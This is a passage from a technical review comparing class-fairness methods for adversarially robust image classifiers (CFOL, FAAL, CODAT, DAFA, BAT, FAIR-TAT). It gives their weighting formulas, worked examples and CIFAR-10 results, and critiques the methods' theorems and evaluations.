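| Dataset | Average robust accuracy, PGD training → CFOL (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, PGD training → CFOL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4 → 50.1 | 23.5 → 32.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.2 → 25.2 | 0 → 4 |
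| STL-10 | 36.9 → 37.6 | 5.9 → 12.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 23.5 → 20.2 | 0 → 2 |
| Imagenette | 62.9 → 61.8 | 28.5 → 39.1 |

On the three datasets with ten classes, the worst class gained 6 to 11 points, and the average changed by little more than a point. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.1%. With 100 or 200 classes, however, the average fell by about 3 points, and only a few more of the worst class's test images were classified correctly. Focusing on individual images, as the 2016 method does, barely helped on CIFAR-10, where worst-class accuracy was 23.7%.

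Part of CFOL's gain on CIFAR-10 depends on how the checkpoint is chosen. For the main results, Pethick and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images. When they chose by worst-class accuracy instead, worst-class accuracy rose from 23.5% to 28.6% for PGD training but only from 32.0% to 32.6% for CFOL. This reduced CFOL's advantage from 8.5 points to 4.0, with nearly equal average accuracies (49.1% and 49.4%).

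Over three runs, worst-class accuracy averaged 20.7% for PGD training and 30.8% for CFOL, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 5.2 points. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Raising γ makes the sampling more uniform. At γ = 0.9, the adversary controls only a tenth of the draws, but worst-class accuracy over three runs was still 27.2%. Average accuracy was 51.1%, half a point below PGD training. A small change in sampling therefore produced much of the benefit, although the runs varied too much to determine the exact share.

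Pethick and colleagues also tried fixed sampling probabilities, which they set from the class accuracies of an earlier network. These didn't improve the worst class, but that is little evidence about whether weights need to adapt during training, because their formula turned the accuracies into nearly equal probabilities. With γ = 0.5, cats would have made up only about 11% or 12% of the draws instead of 10%.

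Under AutoAttack, CFOL raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 12.6% to 20.7% and lowered average accuracy from 46.4% to 44.4%. The CFOL network seems to come from a run with a larger η, since its clean accuracies match that run and not the main one. In Zhi and colleagues' re-test, CFOL's worst-class accuracy was 22.1%, close to the original result, but PGD training reached 18.8%. CFOL thus gained only 3.3 points on the worst class and lost 4.0 points on average. WAT reached 30.9% on the worst class in the same test. CFOL's gain had been 10.3 points under 100-step PGD, a weaker attack that made the method look much better.

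### An earlier min-max-max objective

Pethick and colleagues call their objective min-max-max. The learner minimises over networks, the adversary maximises over classes, and the attack maximises over perturbations. They also describe it as a case of distributionally robust optimisation in which the classes are the groups whose shares can change.

A year later, Zhang and colleagues proposed Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning (FAAL). Like CFOL before it, FAAL uses the min-max-max form and addresses robust fairness through distributionally robust optimisation, although Zhang and colleagues presented the form as a new extension of adversarial training and called FAAL the first attempt at this approach to robust fairness. FAAL differs from CFOL mainly in the middle step, where it limits how far the class mixture may move from equal shares and solves for the worst mixture in each batch.

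## Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning: the worst class mixture within a limit

FAAL modifies ordinary adversarial training by searching for the worst permitted mixture of classes after the attack and before the parameter update. It repeats this search for every batch, whereas WAT changes its class weights once per epoch.

### Three phases in each batch

In the first phase, FAAL attacks the images with PGD as usual. In the second, it calculates an average loss ℓ_c for each of the C classes in the batch and solves

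$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\,\ell_c \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,w)\le\tau,\qquad \sum_{c} w_c = 1$$

where w is a list of class weights, U is the list that gives every class 1/C, and KL is the divergence that TRADES uses, here applied to class shares. In the third phase, FAAL multiplies each image's cross-entropy loss by C times the weight of its class and updates the parameters. When τ is 0, all the weights are equal and FAAL becomes ordinary adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues use PGD training by default, but the middle step also works with the attack and loss of TRADES or MART.

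Zhang and colleagues set the class weights with a different loss from the one that trains the network. This loss is a margin, the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class minus the probability it gives to the right one. The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the network is wrong. With cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, a few images can dominate a class's average.

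For example, suppose a batch holds ten images from each of two classes. In the first class, the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine images and 0.001 on the tenth. In the second, it gives the right answer 0.46 and a wrong answer 0.5 on every image. The first class has 90% accuracy and the second 0%, but their average cross-entropies are 0.79 and 0.78, so cross-entropy ranks the first class as slightly harder. The average margins are about −0.62 and 0.04, which correctly rank the second class as harder. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a PreAct-ResNet18 with each loss, the margin also gave better robust fairness.

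### The case for a limit

Without a limit, the second phase would give all the weight to the class with the highest loss in the batch. The network would then learn from only about a tenth of the attacked images, and that class could change with every batch.

Zhang and colleagues instead justify the limit with two earlier results on distributionally robust optimisation. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved the first in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016). They studied an adversary that reweights individual examples and found that, if performance is measured by error rate, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest ordinary error. The adversary moves weight onto the misclassified examples, each of which counts as exactly one error, so the worst-case error depends only on how many there are.

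That proof does not apply to whole classes. Suppose one network has an error of 50% on both of two classes, and another has 20% on one and 80% on the other. Their average errors are the same, but an adversary that reweights classes can raise the second network's weighted error more. Hu and colleagues had already limited their adversary's divergence, so a limit alone would not solve their problem. They addressed it by adding structural assumptions about how the data can shift. Treating each class as a block is an assumption of this kind, so their result supports FAAL's use of classes more than its use of τ.

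In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that minimising the worst group's loss fails when a large network can fit its training data perfectly. Every group's training loss then approaches zero, whatever the weights, and the weak groups do badly only on new data. Stronger regularisation or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Zhang and colleagues offer the limit τ as an alternative to such regularisation, but it cannot replace it, because weights have no effect on losses of zero, whether or not they are limited. WAT has no such limit and still improves the worst class, so an unrestricted mixture does not always fail in adversarial training. However, WAT's weights change gradually, while FAAL's start afresh in each batch.

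### How the weights depend on the losses

Zhang and colleagues solve the second phase with a general-purpose convex optimiser, but the solution has a simple form. Written out, the constraint is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,w) = -\log C - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\log w_c \;\le\; \tau$$

Give this constraint a multiplier λ and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 a multiplier ν. Setting the derivative with respect to w_c to zero gives

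$$\ell_c + \frac{\lambda}{C\,w_c} - \nu = 0 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad w_c = \frac{\lambda}{C(\nu-\ell_c)}$$

The two constraints determine λ and ν, and ν is always larger than the highest class loss. As a class's loss approaches ν, its weight rises steeply. With ten classes and τ = 0.5, the setting for CIFAR-10, a single class can receive about 57% of the weight, leaving each of the others just under 5% if the rest is split equally.

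Suppose that cats have an average margin of 0.3, three other classes have 0.1 and the remaining six have −0.3. At τ = 0.5, cats get 52% of the weight, the next three classes get 9% each and the last six get 3.5% each. The three classes at 0.1 get less than an equal share of 10%, even though the network is wrong about them on average too. FAAL can therefore underweight the second-weakest classes in a batch while concentrating on the weakest.

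Swapping the two arguments in KL(U‖w) would make the weights proportional to exp(ℓ_c/λ), an exponential rule like Hedge's. In FAAL's order, the divergence becomes infinite if any weight reaches zero, so every class keeps some weight. But the guaranteed minimum is tiny. If nine classes were equally hard and one was easier, the easy class would get only 0.03% of the weight, whereas CFOL samples every class in at least 5% of its draws.

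The weights depend only on the relative sizes of the differences between class losses. If every difference halves, λ halves too and the weights stay the same. FAAL therefore shifts the weights as far as τ allows, however small the class gap is. This keeps extra weight on the weakest class late in training, but also makes the weights sensitive to noise.

### About thirteen images per class

Zhang and colleagues trained with batches of 128 images, which on CIFAR-10 contain about 13 of each class. If the network's robust accuracy on a class is 35%, chance alone can move the accuracy measured on 13 images by around 13 points, nearly half the usual gap between the worst class and the average. Cats will often look like the weakest class in a batch, but another class will sometimes look weaker because its images happened to be difficult.

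The weights varied strongly from batch to batch. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because FAAL can react to rapid changes that a method with one update per epoch would miss. Much of the variation is probably sampling noise, but the noise partly cancels out, since the weights averaged over training agreed well with which classes were weak before fine-tuning. FAAL also sets the weights from the same images that it then trains on, so a class gets extra weight when its images in that batch are unusually hard. FAAL may therefore emphasise hard images to some extent, as well as hard classes.

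On CIFAR-100, a batch of 128 averages little more than one image per class, and about 28 of the 100 classes are missing. Zhang and colleagues give a missing class a margin of −1, the best possible value, so that it receives little weight. They also lower τ to 0.05, which limits any one class to about 8% of the weight. But part of the small shift in weight that this limit allows is then used to separate the classes that are present from those that are absent, which has nothing to do with robustness.

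FAAL works within the batch, so unlike FRL, WAT and CFA, it needs no held-out images to set its weights. It also adds little computation. An epoch on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18 took 2.69 minutes, about 2% longer than with TRADES.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Zhang and colleagues support FAAL with a theorem that compares the loss under the worst permitted mixture, L_FAAL, with the ordinary average of the class losses, L:

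$$\Pr\big(L_{\text{FAAL}} > L\big) \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-\tau n + O(n)}$$

Here n is the number of observed samples, and O(n) stands for a term that may grow in proportion to n. If that term equaled τn, the right side would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The supplement repeats O(n) in the lemma and the proof.

This is probably a misprint. Zhang and colleagues take the lemma partly from Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, who study decisions based on a sample from an unknown distribution. They prove that the worst-case estimate falls below the true expected cost with a probability of at most

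$$(n+1)^{d}\,e^{-rn}$$

where d is the number of possible outcomes and r is the limit on the divergence. The additional term in the exponent is therefore d log(n+1), which grows much more slowly than n. With ten classes, a limit of 0.5 and a single batch of 128 images, the bound is about 2 in 10 million. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, whom Zhang and colleagues also cite, prove a related guarantee for adversarial training in which the extra term does not grow with n at all.

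Even with the exponent corrected, the theorem adds little. The original result is useful when only a sample is available and the true proportions are unknown. Zhang and colleagues' proof replaces the sample with the uniform distribution and the unknown distribution with the class weights. But CIFAR-10's class proportions are known, and they are equal in both the training and the test images. Because equal weights are also one of the mixtures that FAAL's adversary may choose, L_FAAL can never be smaller than L for the same class losses, and showing this requires no probabilistic argument.

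The theorem would be more useful if L were the loss on unseen images, but then the loss on each class could also change, and the proof covers only changes in class proportions. Bennouna and colleagues address this harder problem by reweighting individual images instead of classes, but their guarantee is for average performance.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not limit the class gap either. It gives an upper bound on the average loss, which holds even for a network that fails on cats. A low L_FAAL does limit how badly the network can do on its worst class, because that class could receive 57% of the weight, but this follows from the definition of the objective and applies only to the images used to calculate it.

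An attack changes an image's pixels but not its label, so the proportions of the classes stay the same. The theorem, however, is motivated by the idea that adversarial perturbations shift the class distribution in an unknown way, and that ordinary adversarial training is not robust to this shift. Zhang and colleagues looked for support for this idea in CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with common kinds of image damage. They compared PreAct-ResNet18 networks trained with TRADES, with and without FAAL. FAAL raised worst-class accuracy from 57.3% to 62.4% under Gaussian noise but lowered it from 60.3% to 52.3% under motion blur. It also lowered average accuracy under all nine types of damage tested. FAAL therefore does not protect weak classes against image changes in general, although its worst-class accuracy under blur was higher than that of CFA or WAT.

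### Fine-tuning for two epochs

FAAL can change an existing network quickly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned robust WRN-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, or about 780 parameter updates at a batch size of 128. The learning rate was 0.01 in the first epoch and 0.001 in the second. The table gives robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its second column shows the training method that FAAL's weights were added to.

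| Starting network | FAAL added to | Average robust accuracy, before → after (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, before → after (%) | Average clean accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD | 52.5 → 50.8 | 24.4 → 35.7 | 86.1 → 86.2 |
| PGD | PGD with AWP | 52.5 → 52.5 | 24.4 → 36.9 | 86.1 → 85.5 |
| TRADES | PGD | 52.5 → 50.9 | 23.2 → 35.3 | 84.9 → 86.0 |
| TRADES | PGD with AWP | 52.5 → 52.5 | 23.2 → 35.4 | 84.9 → 85.4 |
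| TRADES | TRADES | 52.5 → 51.4 | 23.2 → 36.1 | 84.9 → 83.8 |
| TRADES with AWP | PGD | 56.2 → 49.9 | 25.8 → 30.6 | 85.4 → 87.0 |
| TRADES with AWP | PGD with AWP | 56.2 → 53.9 | 25.8 → 37.0 | 85.4 → 86.8 |
| TRADES with AWP | TRADES with AWP | 56.2 → 53.7 | 25.8 → 32.9 | 85.4 → 84.3 |

Fine-tuning the TRADES network with FAAL and AWP together raised worst-class accuracy by 12.2 points, while the average moved only from 52.51% to 52.45%. This is one of two rows that seem to show FAAL raising worst-class accuracy without lowering the average. But AWP raises robust accuracy by itself, so adding it during fine-tuning may have hidden a loss from FAAL. The TRADES network trained with AWP from the start had an average 3.7 points higher than the one trained without it.

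The fairer comparisons keep AWP either on or off throughout. When Zhang and colleagues started from the network trained with AWP and kept using it, the average fell by 2.3 points with the PGD loss and 2.5 with the TRADES loss, while the worst class gained 11.2 and 7.1 points. Without AWP at either stage, the average fell by 1.2 to 1.7 points and the worst class gained 11 to 13. FAAL therefore does improve the worst class by a large amount, but it also lowers the average moderately, and adding AWP can hide that drop.

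When FAAL was applied to a TRADES network, clean accuracy rose by 1.0 point if training switched to the PGD loss and fell by 1.1 points if it kept the TRADES loss. FAAL's apparent improvement of clean accuracy on TRADES networks therefore comes largely from the change of loss.

Fine-tuning with equal class weights (τ = 0) separates FAAL's effect from that of the extra training. Zhang and colleagues plot results for τ from 0 to 1 on a TRADES network under the C&W attack. As τ increased, worst-class accuracy tended to rise and average accuracy to fall. They give no AutoAttack result for equal weights, but their short fine-tuning run with WAT on the PGD network is close to that case, because WAT's weights start out equal and change little in so short a time. That run left worst-class accuracy at 25.2% and raised average accuracy to 53.2%, so extra training alone probably explains very little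 of FAAL's 11.3-point worst-class gain on that network. FAAL's average accuracy was 2.3 points below that of the WAT run, compared with 1.7 points below that of the original network.

Fine-tuning for longer did not clearly help. After four, six and eight epochs, worst-class accuracy was 34.0%, 35.8% and 34.9%, and average accuracy stayed between 50.3% and 50.6%.

Testing with weaker attacks exaggerates the improvement here too. For the TRADES network fine-tuned with the PGD loss and AWP, worst-class accuracy rose by 16.2 points under 20-step PGD, compared with 12.2 under AutoAttack.

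FAAL was less effective on a PreAct-ResNet18. Starting from a network trained with TRADES, FAAL with the TRADES loss and no AWP raised worst-class accuracy from 20.7% to 28.3% but lowered average accuracy from 49.1% to 46.4%. FRL reached the same worst-class accuracy with an average of 44.6%. FRL's main disadvantage on this network was its training time. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 80 epochs, which takes about 3.6 hours at their measured speeds, compared with 5.4 minutes for two epochs of FAAL. They suggest that larger networks benefit more from FAAL because they have more capacity for a complex objective.

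### CODAT's closed-form weights

CODAT, from Zhi and colleagues, also looks for a worst mixture within a limit but measures the distance from equal shares differently. (Shah and colleagues abbreviate its name to CODA.) It replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which adds up squared differences:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{(w_c - 1/C)^2}{1/C} \;\le\; \eta$$

The most damaging way to use this allowance is to shift each weight in proportion to the class's distance from the average loss. If R_c is the loss of class c, R̄ the average of the class losses and s their standard deviation, the solution is

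$$w_c = \frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_c - \bar R}{s}\right)$$

Substituting these weights into the weighted loss gives CODAT's objective, the average plus √η times the standard deviation. FAAL's objective has almost the same form when τ is small. Van Parys and colleagues show that the worst case within a small KL limit is approximately the average plus √(2τ) times the standard deviation. CODAT's η of 0.3 for ResNet-18 therefore corresponds to a τ of about 0.15.

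Zhang and colleagues' setting of 0.5 is much more aggressive. Applied to the ten class losses in the earlier example, the two formulas give these weights:

| Class loss | FAAL, τ = 0.5 (%) | FAAL, τ = 0.15 (%) | CODAT, η = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (one class) | 51.8 | 27.3 | 20.1 |
| 0.1 (three classes) | 9.1 | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| −0.3 (six classes) | 3.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

Even with comparable limits, FAAL gives more weight to the single worst class, while CODAT spreads the extra weight over all classes with above-average losses. This should make CODAT less sensitive to a mistake about which class is weakest, which matters because it also estimates class losses from batches of 128 images.

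The simpler formula also shows why CODAT's weights, unlike FAAL's, can be negative. Zhi and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative but drop this condition when they derive the solution. With ten classes, the weights are guaranteed to be non-negative only if η is at most 1/9. At η = 0.3, classes more than 1.8 standard deviations below the average get negative weights.

CODAT differs from FAAL mainly in using cross-entropy both to choose the weights and to train the network. FAAL chooses its weights by margin but trains on cross-entropy, so its updates do not follow the gradient of its stated objective. Zhi and colleagues argue that CODAT also optimises the weights and the network together, whereas earlier methods do so separately. This matters less, because the gradient of CODAT's objective is exactly the one obtained by calculating the weights first and holding them fixed during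 the update. FAAL also calculates its weights first, and the formula for w_c above would let it do so with a simple search for ν instead of a general optimiser.

### CODAT's results against other methods

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, CODAT's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.4 points higher than WAT's, with nearly the same average. That lead is about as large as the usual variation between checkpoints. The lead was wider on SVHN, at 5.3 points, and on CIFAR-10 with the larger WRN-34-10, for which Zhi and colleagues report the following AutoAttack results.

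| Training | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.5 | 22.3 |
| TRADES | 52.2 | 27.7 |
| FRL | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| CFOL | 48.2 | 27.8 |
| WAT | 50.1 | 30.3 |
| CODAT | 50.2 | 33.4 |

CODAT improved on PGD training in both columns, but the PGD network was a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues' PGD network with the same architecture averaged 52.5%. Compared with TRADES, CODAT gained 5.7 points on the worst class and lost 2.0 points on the average, a trade-off much like those of the earlier methods.

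On ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD, CODAT did much better than PGD training and TRADES on cat and deer, but slightly worse on some of the strong classes. It also had the lowest variance between classes of all the methods tested.

To summarise the trade-off, Zhi and colleagues introduce a fairness elasticity coefficient:

$$\mathrm{FEC} = \frac{\exp(\text{relative gain in worst-class accuracy})}{\exp(\text{relative loss in average accuracy})}$$

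CODAT had the highest coefficient under AutoAttack on all four datasets tested. But because the gains are relative, a small improvement from a very low starting point can produce a high coefficient. On CIFAR-100, one more correctly classified image doubled worst-class accuracy and produced a coefficient of 2.81, while a gain of 13.5 points on CIFAR-10 produced only 2.03.

Zhi and colleagues trained networks with 20 values of η and chose one by comparing average and worst-class accuracy under attack, apparently on the test images. Picking the best of so many runs can add a point or two to worst-class accuracy by chance. They describe FAAL as one of the two methods closest to their own but did not include it in their experiments.

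## Similar classes and targeted attacks: DAFA, BAT, FAIR-TAT and TRIX

FRL, CFA, WAT, FAAL and CODAT all assess a class by its own error or loss. DAFA (Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training) also takes into account which classes the misclassified images are assigned to. Three related methods, BAT, FAIR-TAT and TRIX, use this information to change the training attack.

### Cats mistaken for dogs

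Lee and colleagues found that when a TRADES network misclassified attacked images of cats, the worst class on CIFAR-10, it mostly labelled them as similar animals, such as dogs, and rarely as vehicles. With long-tailed data, by contrast, networks tend to mislabel images as the classes with the most training images. Methods modelled on long-tailed learning hold back the easy classes, but on CIFAR-10 these are mostly vehicles, which account for few of the errors on cats.

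An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this view. They removed four of the strong classes (automobile, frog, ship and truck) from CIFAR-10 and repeated PGD adversarial training on the other six. Worst-class robust accuracy rose only from 18.8% with all ten classes to 19.5% with six.

The theory behind DAFA uses the two-Gaussian model with a variable distance between the classes, where an attack again acts like moving the centres closer together. For example, suppose there is one feature, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and ε is 0.5. With the best boundary in each case, the formulas give these differences in error between the hard class and the easy one:

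| Distance between centres | Difference without an attack (points) | Difference under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Lee and colleagues prove that the attack widens the gap more in absolute terms when the classes are close, provided they are not too close to separate well. But the gap roughly doubles at both distances, so the model explains why similar classes have a large gap better than it explains why adversarial training multiplies it.

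They also trained networks to separate birds from one other class at a time. The other classes, from nearest to bird to farthest, were deer, horse and truck. As the distance grew, accuracy on birds rose and the gap in accuracy between the two classes shrank, with both ordinary and adversarial training.

### Moving the nearer boundary

If similar classes cause most of the errors, taking room from them should improve a class's accuracy with less harm to the others than taking room from distant classes for the same gain. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three Gaussian classes in a row. Suppose that class A has its centre at 0, its neighbour B at 2 and the distant class C at −4, all with a standard deviation of 1. The boundaries start halfway between the centres, at 1 and −2.

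Moving the boundary between A and B by 0.09 lowers A's error by 2 percentage points and raises B's by 2.2 points. Getting the same improvement for A from its boundary with C takes a shift of 0.78 and raises C's error by 8.8 points. The shift has to be larger because few examples of A lie near the boundary with C.

Even the less harmful change raises the error of B, and a class in B's position is often weak itself. B already has a higher error than C, and after the change it has a higher error than A. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a different class may become the worst.

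### DAFA's weights and margins

DAFA first trains with ordinary TRADES for 70 of its 110 epochs. During this warm-up it records the probabilities that the network gives to each class on attacked training images. Let p_i(j) be the average probability of class j on attacked images of class i. The value p_i(i) then measures how easy class i is, and p_i(j) measures how similar class i looks to class j. The weight of class i is

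$$W_i = 1 + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\begin{cases} p_i(j)\,p_j(j) & \text{if } p_i(i) < p_j(j)\\[2pt] -\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i) & \text{if } p_i(i) > p_j(j)\end{cases}$$

where λ sets the overall size of the changes. For every pair of classes, the rule takes some weight from the easier class and gives it to the harder one. The amount is large when attacked images of the harder class look like the easier class, and when the easier class has accuracy to spare.

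Suppose there are three classes, λ is 1 and the usual margin is 8/255. The first three columns of figures are invented probabilities, and the last two follow from the rule.

| Attacked images of | Cat | Dog | Truck | Weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 11.1/255 |
| Dog | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 5.9/255 |
| Truck | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 7.0/255 |

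Dog transfers 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of its weight to cat. Truck transfers 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 to cat and 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425 to dog. Cat's weight is therefore 1 + 0.30 + 0.085 = 1.385, and dog's is 1 − 0.30 + 0.0425 = 0.7425. Dog loses the most weight even though truck is much easier. If these probabilities were accuracies, the rule of Benz and colleagues would instead increase dog's weight, because its 0.60 is below the average of 0.62.

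After the warm-up, DAFA trains on

$$W_y\,L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le W_y\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Each class's weight multiplies both its clean loss and its margin, while β is the same for every class. Hard classes therefore tend to get larger margins than the easier classes they resemble, as in FRL but not in CFA. But a fairly hard class such as dog can get a smaller margin than usual if it resembles an even harder class.

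DAFA calculates the weights only once and takes the probabilities from attacks that training performs anyway, so it adds almost no computation. The length of the warm-up matters little; worst-class robust accuracy was 30.5% with 70 epochs and 29.6% with 10.

### DAFA's results

Lee and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks with Adaptive Auto Attack, over three runs and the last five checkpoints of each.

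| Dataset | Average robust accuracy, TRADES → DAFA (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, TRADES → DAFA (%) | Average clean accuracy, TRADES → DAFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.8 → 49.1 | 21.3 → 30.5 | 82.0 → 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6 → 25.1 | 1.3 → 2.3 | 58.3 → 58.1 |
| STL-10 | 31.4 → 30.0 | 7.7 → 10.7 | 61.1 → 60.5 |

On CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy rose by 9.2 points and average accuracy fell by 0.7. In the same comparison, WAT reached 28.6% worst-class accuracy but only 46.3% on average. The worst-class gain on CIFAR-100 again amounts to about one test image. STL-10 has 800 test images per class, so its 3-point gain is more meaningful, although average accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

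Weight averaging made DAFA's result on CIFAR-10 even better. With CFA's longer training schedule and ordinary averaging, TRADES and DAFA both had an average robust accuracy of 50.6%, but worst-class accuracy was 30.0% with DAFA and 22.2% with TRADES. Average clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower with DAFA. This comparison is better evidence for DAFA than the main results because both networks used averaging.

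Most of DAFA's gain comes from the weights on the clean loss. On a ResNet-18, the weights alone added 6.8 points and the margins another 2.4. On WRN28, they added 4.1 and 3.9 points. Larger margins for hard classes do harm in PGD adversarial training, where the weights alone raised worst-class accuracy from 18.3% to 25.5%, but adding the margins reduced it to 21.8%.

Stronger adjustment helps only up to a point. As λ rose from 0.5 to 1.5, worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.1% to 32.0%, while the average fell from 49.5% to 48.4%. At λ = 2 both fell, to 29.3% and 47.4%, probably because the rule had weakened some neighbours of the hardest class so much that one of them became the weakest.

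The contribution of the similarity itself is less clear. When Lee and colleagues instead measured similarity by the angle between the classes' average features inside the network, worst-class accuracy was 29.6%, almost as high as with the probabilities. They report that these feature similarities varied little. If so, the rule moved nearly the same amount of weight between every pair of classes, and the order of the classes by difficulty accounted for most of the improvement. Comparing DAFA with weights of the same size that ignored similarity would show how much similarity adds.

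### BAT and the two ends of an attack

In 2022, Sun and colleagues had already studied which classes are mistaken for which. Their method, Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), addresses two imbalances, which they describe in terms of source-class and target-class fairness. Images from some classes (the source) take fewer attack steps to change the network's answer, and some wrong answers (the target) attract far more attacked images than others.

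Sun and colleagues measured how hard each class was to attack by counting how many very small steps (0.4/255) the attack needed. Classes that needed fewer steps had lower robust accuracy, which is close to true by definition. A more informative result is that classes that were more often the wrong answer also tended to have lower robust accuracy.

BAT runs PGD on each image until the network's answer becomes wrong, for at most ten steps. It keeps two points from the attack's path: the last one that the network classified correctly, x_last, and the first one that it misclassified, x_first. If the attack never succeeds, it keeps the final two points. The training loss is

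$$L\big(f(x_{\text{last}}),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{first}})\big) + \alpha\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f(x_{\text{last}})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f(x_{\text{first}})\big)\Big]$$

where U gives every class the same probability and α sets the weight of the last term. Stopping at the boundary deals with the unequal difficulty. An image of a cat may need only one step of 2/255, while an image of an automobile may withstand all ten, so cats usually get weaker attacks. The α term deals with the unequal pull by penalising predictions that favour any class. It also discourages confidence in the right answer.

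On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, BAT had an average robust accuracy of 55.5% and a worst-class robust accuracy of 29.7% against 20-step PGD, compared with 52.6% and 26.2% for TRADES at β = 6. BAT also had the highest worst-class clean accuracy, at 74.1% compared with 63.7% for TRADES. On Imagenette, BAT improved on TRADES by 1.8 points for the worst class and 0.4 points on average.

The ablations suggest that the two parts have different effects. Without the α term, worst-class clean accuracy was 71.2%, but worst-class robust accuracy was 26.1%, no better than with TRADES. Applying the α term to only one of the two points lowered average clean accuracy from 85.0% to 83.3% or 82.5%, but applying it to both raised it to 87.1%, which is hard to explain.

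Later tests did not reproduce BAT's gain in robustness. One of these was in *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024), which tested the last checkpoint of a PreAct-ResNet18.

| Test | Attack | Average robust accuracy, TRADES → BAT (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, TRADES → BAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | PGD | 52.6 → 55.5 | 26.2 → 29.7 |
| Medi and colleagues | PGD | 53.1 → 49.8 | 24.3 → 22.1 |
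| Medi and colleagues | AutoAttack | 49.8 → 44.1 | 18.7 → 18.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Adaptive Auto Attack | 49.5 → 45.9 | 20.9 → 17.8 |

Lee and colleagues did reproduce the clean accuracies almost exactly, measuring 87.2% on average and 74.0% for the worst class. Their BAT networks were therefore probably similar to the original, and the stronger attack may explain much of the drop in robust accuracy. It cannot explain all of it, because BAT also did worse than TRADES in the PGD re-test. BAT improves clean accuracy on hard classes, but nothing in the re-tests suggests that it protects better against attacks.

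### FAIR-TAT's choice of targets

The attacks in the methods so far are untargeted, meaning that they increase the loss on the true class and accept any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and changes the image so that the loss for label t falls:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, t)\big)\Big)$$

Here k counts the attack steps and α is the step size. Fair Targeted Adversarial Training (FAIR-TAT) trains on these images with their true labels. The FAIR-TAT paper prints a plus sign in this formula, which would move the image away from the target, but its algorithm minimises the loss as intended.

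An untargeted attack usually crosses the nearest boundary, so attacked cat images tend to be classified as dogs during training too. Medi and colleagues argue that this keeps pushing the boundaries between similar classes while leaving the regions of the easy classes intact. Targeted attacks can move some of these images towards the easy classes instead.

To choose the targets, FAIR-TAT measures how strongly each class attracts errors:

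$$\mathrm{FPS}(c) = \frac{\text{number of images wrongly classified as } c}{\text{number of misclassified images}}$$

On published robust models for CIFAR-10, cat and airplane both had high scores, even though airplane has fairly high robust accuracy. A class can therefore withstand attacks well and still cause many errors in other classes.

For each image, the method draws a target at random in proportion to these scores, excluding the true class. If 20% of errors go to cat, then cat is the target for somewhat more than 20% of truck images on average, depending on truck's own score, even if the classifier never mistakes attacked trucks for cats. The scores measure how often errors go to each class overall, not how often one particular class is mistaken for another, so FAIR-TAT uses less information about similarity than DAFA. Medi and colleagues suggest choosing targets for each image separately,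 but think this would take too much computation for now.

FAIR-TAT also uses CFA's margin rule, which gives hard classes smaller margins. Comparing full CFA with and without the targeted attacks therefore isolates their effect most cleanly, because both networks have the same margin rule and filtered weight averaging. The table includes this comparison and one without CFA's averaging, for a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

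| Starting method | Average robust accuracy, without → with FAIR-TAT (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, without → with FAIR-TAT (%) | Worst-class clean accuracy, without → with FAIR-TAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.7 → 45.0 | 15.4 → 18.7 | 67.3 → 73.7 |
| PGD with CFA | 47.4 → 47.0 | 19.3 → 24.1 | 68.1 → 72.0 |
| TRADES | 49.8 → 48.6 | 18.7 → 20.8 | 62.9 → 68.1 |
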